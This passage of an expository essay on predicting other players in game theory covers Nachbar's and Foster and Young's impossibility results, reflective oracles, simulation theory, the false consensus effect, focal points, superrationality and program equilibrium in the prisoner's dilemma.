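| Both show heads | Ann heads, Bob tails | Bob |
| Ann heads, Bob tails | Both show tails | Ann |
| Ann tails, Bob heads | Both show heads | Ann |
| Both show tails | Ann tails, Bob heads | Bob |

Whoever wins the first round loses all the others. Suppose both start with heads, so Ann wins. Bob then switches to tails, which rules out both "always heads" and "always tails", so Ann becomes certain that he is tossing a coin. She thinks heads is as good as tails and keeps showing it, losing every time, while Bob predicts her perfectly.

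Adding the missing plans to the players' priors may not solve the problem, because it changes the players' beliefs, and their best responses to the new beliefs may be more complicated plans that are still missing. Nachbar proved that for many games this remedy can't work, however many strategies the players add, if they choose them in an even-handed way.

Nachbar calls the strategies that players regard as ordinary *conventional*, and a set of conventional strategies *neutral* if it meets five requirements:

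- It doesn't depend on the game's payoffs.
- It treats the players, and the names of their options, alike.
- If it includes a strategy, it also includes trivial variants, such as one that shows tails wherever the original shows heads.
- Giving a player more options doesn't remove any strategies.
- For every strategy that randomises, it includes a deterministic one that makes only choices the first might have made.

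The set of all strategies that a finite computer program can carry out is neutral, for example.

The theorem applies to infinitely repeated games between two players, neither of whom has a weakly dominant choice in a single round. If the set of conventional strategies is neutral, the players can't both have priors that let them learn to predict every conventional opponent and also have a conventional best response. The proof generally requires players who care little about the future, but in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors it works however patient they are.

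In matching pennies, for any deterministic conventional strategy Ann might use, neutrality implies that Bob has a conventional strategy of predicting what hers would have her show and showing the opposite. If they play these strategies, Ann loses every round. If her prior lets her learn to predict Bob's play, she will eventually foresee the losses and see that tossing a coin would be better. Her original strategy therefore wasn't a best response to her prior.

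Ann can't avoid this problem by randomising. A strategy that randomises is a best response only if every deterministic strategy it might turn into is also a best response. At least one of those is conventional and so, as just shown, is not a best response. Therefore, none of Ann's conventional strategies is a best response.

Counting every conceivable strategy as conventional doesn't help either. Ann would then have a conventional best response, but for any prediction method she used, some conventional opponent would always do something other than what it predicted, like the contrary machines in the previous section.

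Players who begin in equilibrium can predict each other and best-respond without difficulty. But something other than experience of the game has already coordinated their beliefs, so learning doesn't explain how they reached equilibrium. Nachbar doesn't claim that players must, or even probably will, fail to predict each other.

The theorem also conflicts with an attractive principle of rationality, that a player should consider an opponent capable of whatever strategy the player finds best. Suppose Ann and Bob play a game in which both do badly whenever they make the same choice. If Ann could learn to predict an opponent who uses her own deterministic strategy, she would foresee a run of bad results and want to change her strategy. The same is true of any deterministic strategy she might choose, so every player has to be a little naive about opponents like themselves.

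### Why small uncertainties about payoffs matter

Nachbar's theorem concerns Bayesian players and depends on what counts as a reasonable prior. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) avoids both restrictions. Its players may start with any beliefs and use any method of learning from the moves they see. But the paper assumes that neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome.

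Foster and Young illustrate this by playing for treats instead of pennies. If both players show heads, Bob buys Ann an ice cream. If both show tails, he buys her a milk shake. When the coins differ, she buys him a coke or a bag of chips. Each knows only their own tastes, which stay the same from day to day.

Even a slight preference changes how a perfectly rational player behaves. Suppose Ann values a match on heads at 1.1 instead of 1, and her other payoffs are the usual 1 and −1. If she thinks Bob will show heads with probability p, heads earns her 2.1p − 1 on average and tails earns her 1 − 2p. These are equal only when p is 20/41, about 0.488. If she expects him to toss a fair coin, heads earns her 0.05 on average and tails earns her 0, so she always shows heads.

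For players who care only about the current round, the argument has five steps:

1. Unless Ann's forecast makes heads and tails exactly equally good, she is certain to show one of them. The same is true of Bob.
2. As with Holmes and Moriarty, two players who forecast well can't both be making certain choices, because the game has no equilibrium without randomising.
3. At least one of them, say Bob, must therefore be randomising. He does this only if his forecast leaves him exactly indifferent between the two sides.
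4. His forecast depends on his initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, or about a million, so he has at most a million possible forecasts.
5. Each forecast makes the two sides equally good only for a very thin slice of the tastes he might have. If tastes can vary continuously, the probability that his fall exactly on any of these slices is zero.

The argument assumes that Bob's forecast doesn't depend on his own tastes. This is reasonable, because he can't learn what Ann likes from how much he likes milk shakes. So in every round at least one player makes a bad forecast.

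The argument is harder for patient players, because they might follow elaborate, non-random plans that are sometimes predictable. Foster and Young consider a long stretch in which both players forecast well. Each player can guarantee an average of about 0 by tossing a coin, and one player's gains nearly cancel the other's, so neither can expect much more than 0. If Ann were almost certain to show heads, Bob would foresee it, win the round and toss a coin from then on, which would earn him more than this limit. So both must be randomising throughout the stretch. Each must then be indifferent between showing heads every time and tails every time, which again has probability zero.

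The general theorem starts from a zero-sum game between two players with finitely many options, in which every equilibrium gives every option a positive probability. Before play begins, small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution permanently change the payoffs. The players know the distribution and their own payoffs, are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's actions. If the changes are small enough, for almost all of the resulting payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

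"Learning to predict" is a modest standard here. A player must learn the approximate probability with which the opponent intends to show each side of a coin, but doesn't have to predict which side will appear. The player can make occasional bad forecasts, as long as the average squared error falls to zero.

Foster and Young extend the result to any finite game whose payoffs change by normally distributed amounts. These changes are occasionally large enough to turn any game into one that contains something like matching pennies, so prediction has some chance of failing.

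The theorem does not rule out regularities that an onlooker could see. If both players use fictitious play in ordinary matching pennies, each shows heads about half the time in the long run, as in equilibrium. Each also comes to expect heads with probability one half, even though neither is randomising and the next move may be certain. Similarly, players can have accurate beliefs about the whole range of opponents they might face and still be wrong about almost every particular one.

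### Settling for almost the best response

Foster and Young's argument depends on players who stop randomising whenever another choice earns even slightly more. Suppose Ann instead accepts any choice that comes within 0.1 of the best. If Bob tosses a fair coin, she earns 0.05 by showing heads and 0.025 by tossing a coin of her own. The difference is less than 0.1, so she is willing to toss. If Bob has the same tolerance, each can correctly expect the other to toss a fair coin.

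This shows that almost rational players can predict one another accurately, but not how they would learn to do so. In 2003 the same two economists proposed a method in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*. Each player adopts a hypothesis about the opponents' strategies, plays an almost-best response to it, frequently tests it against recent moves, and replaces it if it fails. If Ann assumes that Bob chooses his moves by tossing a fair coin, but he plays heads in 80 of the last 100 rounds, she drops the assumption and tries another.

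A player who tests hypotheses about an opponent's strategy can adopt one they hadn't taken seriously before. A Bayesian player can't do this if the strategy started with a probability of zero, because its probability will stay at zero. However, the player who tests hypotheses will sometimes discard a correct one, since even a fair coin occasionally produces 80 heads in 100 tosses if the match goes on long enough.

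Players who use this approach are not perfectly rational, but they need little computation. With simple hypotheses, a player only has to count moves and roughly compare payoffs, which an ordinary computer can do. But finding a hypothesis that survives may take a long time, especially when the opponent is also changing theirs.

### Reflective oracles

Another solution keeps perfect rationality and Bayes' rule but gives the players an imaginary tool, the *reflective oracle*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano invented in 2015. It answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A player can ask whether a program will output heads with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

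That last rule deals with programs that do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own output is more likely than not to be heads, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the answer were always yes, the program would always output tails and the answer would be false. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time and no half the time, so the program outputs heads with a probability of exactly one half, which makes either answer acceptable.

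In matching pennies, Ann tries to match Bob's coin and Bob tries to differ from hers. Suppose each asks whether the other is more likely to show heads. If Bob were more likely to show heads, Ann would learn this and always show heads. Bob would then learn that and show tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that Bob is more likely to show tails leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent answer is that each shows heads half the time, so both randomise as they would in equilibrium, although each was only trying to best-respond.

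Players can get a grain of truth by considering all the strategies that a program can carry out with the oracle's help. These programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a prior can give each one some probability. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that this class also contains best responses to such priors, because a program can find them by asking the oracle which of two choices is better. The players therefore don't have to keep adding strategies to the class.

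Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 work focused on players who don't know what game they are in and didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their own paper fully solves it. In any infinitely repeated game whose payoffs a program can compute, players who best-respond to suitable priors over this class eventually play almost as they would in equilibrium.

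Players who don't know the game need to explore, but a Bayesian player may wrongly decide that exploring is too dangerous. Players can instead use *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, best-responds to it for a while, then picks again. The probability that each player is choosing an almost-best response then approaches 1. This doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two such players may not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

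These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems, because each theorem depends on an assumption that fails here. Nachbar assumed that every randomising strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the set. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that goes through a numbered list of all the programs. In round t, it uses the oracle to find what program number t would do, then does something else. Every deterministic program therefore differs from this strategy in at least one round, so the strategy has no deterministic counterpart.

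Foster and Young assumed that payoffs can be any number within a range. A program can specify only some of these numbers, and under a continuous distribution the probability of drawing one that a program can specify is zero. Their theorem covers *almost* all payoffs, so it need not cover any of them. Even so, two choices would tie exactly in an ordinary calculation only by a remarkable coincidence. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle can produce such ties. Some programs run forever without an answer, and the probabilities the oracle assigns to their outputs, which affect the players' forecasts, are not completely fixed.

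No computer can calculate a reflective oracle's answers exactly. The best available is a *limit-computable* oracle, for which a program can produce a series of guesses that get arbitrarily close to the right probabilities. But there is no way to tell how close a given guess is, so a player with a deadline can't know whether the current one is good enough. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes its result as "purely theoretical", though these approximations give some hope of practical versions.

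The players must also all consult the same oracle, which is an even more awkward requirement. Many reflective oracles are possible, and they can answer some questions differently. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify this assumption for people, except perhaps for members of a common culture. The shared oracle coordinates the players' beliefs before they have seen each other move, and Nachbar argued that learning would need this kind of help.

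### Players who also predict themselves

Researchers have since applied the idea to prediction more generally, as in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), and to players who are uncertain about their own behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues use it to build a player that predicts its own later moves instead of planning them.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory on players who predict their own actions along with everything else. An ordinary Bayesian player has beliefs about everything except their own strategy, which they treat as a free choice. In this theory, each hypothesis a player considers describes a whole universe that includes the player. A player's own choice can therefore count as evidence about what similar players will do.

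Meulemans and colleagues prove that if such players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each player then best-responds to their own beliefs, including any belief that their choices are correlated with other players' choices. This equilibrium can differ from a Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the others' strategies as fixed.

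To provide the grain of truth, they extend reflective oracles to these players and propose an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. It answers questions about a single forecast, which averages the predictions of all programs that can consult the inductor, within certain limits. Programs that never finish contribute less to the average, whereas a reflective oracle has to fill in the missing probabilities.

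The inductor is no easier to build than a reflective oracle, since it also relies on information that no computer can fully calculate. Its players must all start from the same prior, while players with a reflective oracle can start from different ones. They can also ask only a limited number of questions before each action, so they can plan any fixed number of rounds ahead but, unlike players with a reflective oracle, can't find the best plan for a game that never ends.

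## When does being alike make prediction easier?

If Ann and Bob think alike, Ann can predict Bob by asking what she would do in his position. If he also knows what she knows, he will probably do the same. In a contest this gives neither of them an advantage, because Bob can predict her in the same way. But if they want to meet or cooperate, both can gain from it.

### Using one's own mind as a model

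Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people predict one another in everyday life. Supporters of the *theory-theory* think people rely on a largely unconscious theory of how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an example of a rule such a theory might contain: if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, they will usually decide to take that action. If Ann knows that Bob wants a newspaper and that he believes the corner shop sells them, she can use this rule to predict that he will go there.

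Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately proposed an alternative, *simulation theory*, in 1986, and Alvin Goldman also defended it early on. On this view, Ann doesn't need the rule, because she already has a mind that makes decisions. She pretends to have Bob's beliefs and desires, lets her own mind reach a decision from them, and expects him to decide the same thing. In *Folk Psychology*, Stich and Nichols (1992) compare applying the rule to using aerodynamic theory to calculate how a new plane will fly. They compare simulation to watching a model of the plane in a wind tunnel, with Ann's own mind as the model.

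Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, argues that using one's own brain to stand in for similar brains saves effort because it removes the need to store a theory of them. Gordon also thinks that people start by treating the facts as the same for everyone and correct for differences only when something doesn't fit.

Ann's simulation of Bob is accurate only if her mind works like his and she starts from his beliefs and desires. Similarly, a model plane in a wind tunnel is useful only if it has the right shape and the air flows over it as it would over the real plane.

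The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that simulation could work without a theory. If you imagine being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what you imagine happening depends on what you know about bridges. Heal and Goldman replied that people resemble one another, not bridges, so Ann can go through the same process as Bob without a theory of it. This reply applies only where people are alike, and Heal limits simulation mainly to rational thought. Ann can work out that Bob will phone a restaurant if he wants sushi and believes the restaurant will take his order. But if he has taken a drug she has never tried, she can't learn its effects by imagining that she has taken it.

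Ann can also mispredict Bob by starting from her own information instead of his. One version of this mistake, which psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*, is assuming that others know what you know. The Berlin participants who had solved the one-player guessing game may have made this mistake when they expected similar guesses from people who hadn't practised the game.

Stich and Nichols argue that people make other mistakes in predicting behaviour that simulation can't explain. In one experiment, people agreed to buy a lottery ticket for a dollar, and the seller later tried to buy it back. Those who had been handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, while those who had picked their own asked for $8.67. Stich described this situation to large classes of students, and almost none predicted the difference. If the students had been simulating the ticket holders, their own minds should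 have produced the same odd behaviour.

However, the students considered both cases together, while each ticket holder had experienced only one. Asking for different prices looks foolish when you compare the two cases, so the students may have been simulating a different situation. But supporters of simulation can use this defence to explain away almost any failed prediction, by saying that the person started from the wrong inputs.

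An experiment with children is harder to explain away. A child and another person both saw that a box contained only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then moved one item from the box to a bag while one of them couldn't see, and told that person about the move. Four-year-olds who hadn't seen the move worked out that the bag contained a chocolate nut. But when the other person hadn't seen it, most four-year-olds said that person didn't know what was in the bag. If they had been simulating, they should have expected the other person to make the same inference they had made themselves. It seems more likely that they had not yet learned that people can find things out by inference.

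*Against Simulation* (Saxe, 2005) also cites people's errors as evidence that they use an intuitive theory to predict decisions. Most researchers now accept that people use both simulation and an intuitive theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the evidence doesn't establish how much each contributes.

### When people assume that others agree with them

If people use themselves as a model, their predictions should lean towards their own choices. Ross, Greene and House (1977) found this pattern in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. Each of 320 Stanford students read one of four stories that ended in a choice, estimated how many of their peers would choose each option, and said what they would choose themselves. In one story, a film crew has recorded a shopper praising a supermarket and asks to use the recording in a commercial. The table shows three of the four stories.

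| Choice | Students who made it | Average estimate by those who made it | Average estimate by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the supermarket use the recording | 66% | 76% | 57% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| Pay a speeding fine instead of contesting it | 46% | 72% | 52% |

Across all four stories, students who made a choice estimated that it was about 17 percentage points more common than students who rejected it did. Ross and colleagues called this the false consensus effect. People can show the effect and still underestimate how many others agree with them. Students who wanted to write their paper alone thought that 67% would do the same, when 80% did.

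The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that this kind of projection can be good statistics. Ann's own choice is evidence about other people, because she is one member of the population she is trying to predict. Suppose she has no idea how many people would let the supermarket use the recording, and considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after seeing n people choose, s of whom say yes, she should expect the share to be

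(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no other evidence, someone who would say yes should expect two-thirds of people to say yes, and someone who would say no should expect one-third to say yes. Both have reasoned correctly, but their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, about twice the average gap that Ross and colleagues found.

A simpler argument also supports projection. When a yes-or-no question divides people unevenly, most people are in the majority. So if everyone guesses that most others agree with them, most of them will be right.

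But Ann's own choice should matter less as she learns about other people. Suppose she hears that 20 people chosen at random all said yes. If she would say yes too, the formula gives 22/23, or 95.7%. If she would say no, it gives 21/23, or 91.3%. Her own answer should now change her estimate by only about 4 points.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested whether people make this adjustment. Their participants remained biased towards their own answers even when they knew that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer. In another experiment, participants gave their own answer more weight than one other person's, although each was a sample of one. In a third, 122 students estimated how many people would agree with 40 statements from a personality test. Neither warning them about the bias nor showing them the true percentage after each estimate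 made a significant difference. Dawes was right that some projection is reasonable, but people seem to project out of habit, even when they have better evidence.

People may also disagree about what others will do because they imagine different situations. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports that the effect tends to be larger for questions that leave more room for interpretation. Someone who pictures a friendly film crew and someone who pictures a pushy one could each be right about how people would respond to the crew they imagined.

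### Finding the same answer without talking

Shared ways of thinking are especially useful when people need to make the same choice but can't communicate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. Any place and time would work if both chose it. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Game theorists call such a choice a *focal point*, an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too.

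If Ann expects Bob at Grand Central, she goes there, and if Bob expects her to think this, he goes there too. Each further step of reasoning supports the same choice, whereas Holmes and Moriarty could never settle on a station because each new step gave one of them a reason to change his mind.

But Ann still has to find the focal point, and she can look for it in several ways. Suppose she and Bob win a prize if they write down the same positive whole number:

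- She can write *whatever comes to mind*. This might be 7, because it is her favourite.
- She can guess *what will come to Bob's mind*. If his birthday is on the 12th, this might be 12.
- She can look for *a rule that both of them would find*. Few people's favourite number is 1, but "choose the smallest" picks out a single number, while "choose your favourite" may not.

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared people who could give any answer they liked with people who were trying to match a partner. Those trying to match agreed much more often, so they weren't just writing down the first thing that came to mind. It is harder to tell whether they were guessing what would come to their partner's mind or looking for a rule, because both methods often lead to the same answer.

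### Asking what we should do

A level-k model can explain focal points if level-0 players favor whatever stands out, since players at higher levels then choose it to match them. Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed a different explanation, *team reasoning*. Ann asks what she and Bob should do as a team and then does her part, instead of predicting Bob's choice and best-responding to it.

The two explanations sometimes predict different choices. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose one of three discs. Two are marked 10 and look identical, and the third is marked 9. Ann and Bob see the discs in different random positions. If they choose the same disc, both receive the amount printed on it. Otherwise they get nothing.

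A level-1 player expects the other to choose at random. Either of the 10s is then worth 3.33 on average and the 9 is worth 3, so the player picks one of the 10s. Players at higher levels do the same. But since nothing distinguishes the two 10s, a pair of these players matches only half the time and earns 5 each on average. Two team reasoners notice that "choose the 9" is the best rule that guarantees a match, so they both follow it and earn 9 each.

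Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden compared team reasoning with the cognitive hierarchy model in two experiments, published in 2010. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported the cognitive hierarchy model. They concluded that how people reason depends on the context.

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, looked for features of a game that affect whether people reason as a team. They used games with three equilibria, two of which were equivalent, as the two 10s are here. People were more likely to reason as a team when the best option for the team also divided the money more equally than the others did. They were less likely to do so when both players would earn more by coordinating on either of the other options. The game with the discs has this difficulty, because Ann has to give up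 the chance of a 10 to get a reliable 9.

Like a problem solver, a team reasoner works out an answer without first predicting what her partner will do. But she needs some reason to think that her partner will reason the same way. If Ann chooses the 9 and Bob picks one of the 10s, for example, she gets nothing.

Focal points also work less well when people prefer different ones. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2008 that even tiny differences in payoffs can cause large failures of coordination. Schelling had thought that, since "beggars cannot be choosers", players would accept whatever signal they had.

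Suppose Ann would slightly prefer to meet at the station and Bob would slightly prefer the park. They miss each other if both go to their own favourite place or if both give way. They meet only if one insists and the other gives way, so thinking alike doesn't help them.

Two people who are alike can fail to coordinate even when they want the same outcome. If a phone call is cut off and both people immediately call back, neither gets through. Similarity helps them coordinate only if they need to make the same choice, or if they can use some difference between them, such as who made the original call, to decide who does what.

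### Playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Deterministic copies with the same information can only tie at rock-paper-scissors, because they always make the same choice. This could be much more useful in the prisoner's dilemma, where Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann and her copy can't end up in the top right or bottom left cell, because they would have to choose differently to get there. They can only get 2 each or 1 each, so it seems that Ann should cooperate.

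In his 1983 *Scientific American* column, Douglas Hofstadter extended this argument to players who aren't copies of each other. He reasoned that if a problem has one rational answer, all perfectly rational players who recognise each other as such will find it. They should therefore compare what happens if everybody cooperates with what happens if everybody defects, and cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrational*. It requires the other player to be rational in the same sense. If someone follows the whole argument, expects Ann to cooperate and then defects, they get 3 and she gets nothing.

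The resemblance doesn't have to be perfect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out. Let r be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as Ann, whichever she makes. If she treats her choice as evidence of the other player's, then

- cooperating is worth 2r
- defecting is worth 1 × r + 3 × (1 − r), or 3 − 2r

Cooperating is better if r is above three quarters. Philosophers call this way of reasoning *evidential* decision theory, because Ann judges each choice by the evidence it would give her about the world.

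Supporters of *causal* decision theory reply that Ann should consider only what her choice would cause. She can't affect what her copy does, so she should defect, which is still her dominant strategy. These supporters can admit that two copies who think this way will get only 1 each, but still hold that neither could have done better by choosing differently.

In 1979, David Lewis connected this dispute with *Newcomb's problem*, in which a person may take either a closed box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if they expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes always adds $1,000, but people who do so usually find the closed box empty.

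Lewis argued that each player in a prisoner's dilemma faces Newcomb's problem. Suppose Ann gets $1,000 if she defects and $1 million if her copy cooperates. The copy's choice determines whether she gets the million, just as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already described the dilemma as a symmetrical version of Newcomb's problem.

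With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice under evidential decision theory if r is above 50.05%, so two people need to be only slightly alike. This supports Lewis's point that the dispute extends beyond bizarre cases with near-perfect predictors.

Leslie (1991) finds the case for cooperating overwhelming and criticises Lewis for resisting it. Leslie imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which each person has an exact double who does whatever they do. Someone who wants a bird killed in the other half only has to throw a stone at the matching bird in their own. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and argues that it guarantees the result as well as true causation does.

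Philosophers still disagree, and experiments with real twins don't settle the question. Twins cooperate more often than strangers do, but that may be because they care more about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no suggestion that they cooperate because of this argument.

Whichever theory is right, Ann can't exploit her copy by predicting it, because it would respond to her in the same way. She can be sure what it will do only once she has decided what to do herself.

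### Programs that read each other

The causal objection disappears if one player's decision procedure really does affect what the other player does. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines that players submit computer programs to play on their behalf, and that each program can read the other's text. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

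If both submit this program, the programs match and each player gets 2. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program defects, and he can get at most 1. The two programs therefore form a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

Ann's program only has to compare its own text with that of Bob's program. It doesn't have to predict what Bob's program will do, or even run it, so the two programs avoid an endless regress of simulating each other. A causal decision theorist can also accept the result, because Bob's choice of program changes how Ann's program acts.

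People make similar conditional commitments without computers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of legal contracts, in which each side commits to do its part if the other does. Another example is a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. If every shop makes this promise, none can win customers by undercutting the others. Prices can then stay at the level a monopolist would charge, which benefits the shops at their customers' expense.

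The main weakness of Tennenholtz's program is that it defects against any program with a different text, even one that would always treat it the same way. If Bob adds a harmless extra line, both players lose the benefit of cooperating. They therefore have to agree on an exact text in advance or find one that is a focal point.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts, and so respond the same way to opponents that act alike. These programs need a way to avoid simulating each other forever. Suppose Ann's program cooperates immediately 5% of the time, and otherwise runs Bob's program against her own and copies the result. If Bob's program works the same way, one of the simulations will eventually cooperate immediately. The program that ran it copies it, as does each earlier program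 in the chain, so Ann and Bob both cooperate. If Bob's program always defects instead, he gets 3 when Ann's program cooperates immediately, which happens 5% of the time, and 1 otherwise. That averages 1.10, less than the 2 he would get by cooperating.

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result. Let a player's *threat point* be the lowest average payoff that the others can hold them to, even if the player responds as well as possible. A program equilibrium can produce any outcome of independently chosen strategies that gives each player at least their threat point. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat point is 1. The players can therefore sustain either full cooperation or an unequal arrangement in which Ann always cooperates and Bob defects a quarter of the time. In the unequal arrangement, she averages 1.5 and he averages 2.25. The players can't determine which arrangement to choose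 just by reading each other's programs.

In matching pennies, both threat points are 0. Because the game is zero-sum, neither player can average more than 0 without pushing the other below their threat point. So although programs that read each other can double both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, from 1 to 2, their equilibrium payoffs in matching pennies are no better than if both players flipped fair coins.
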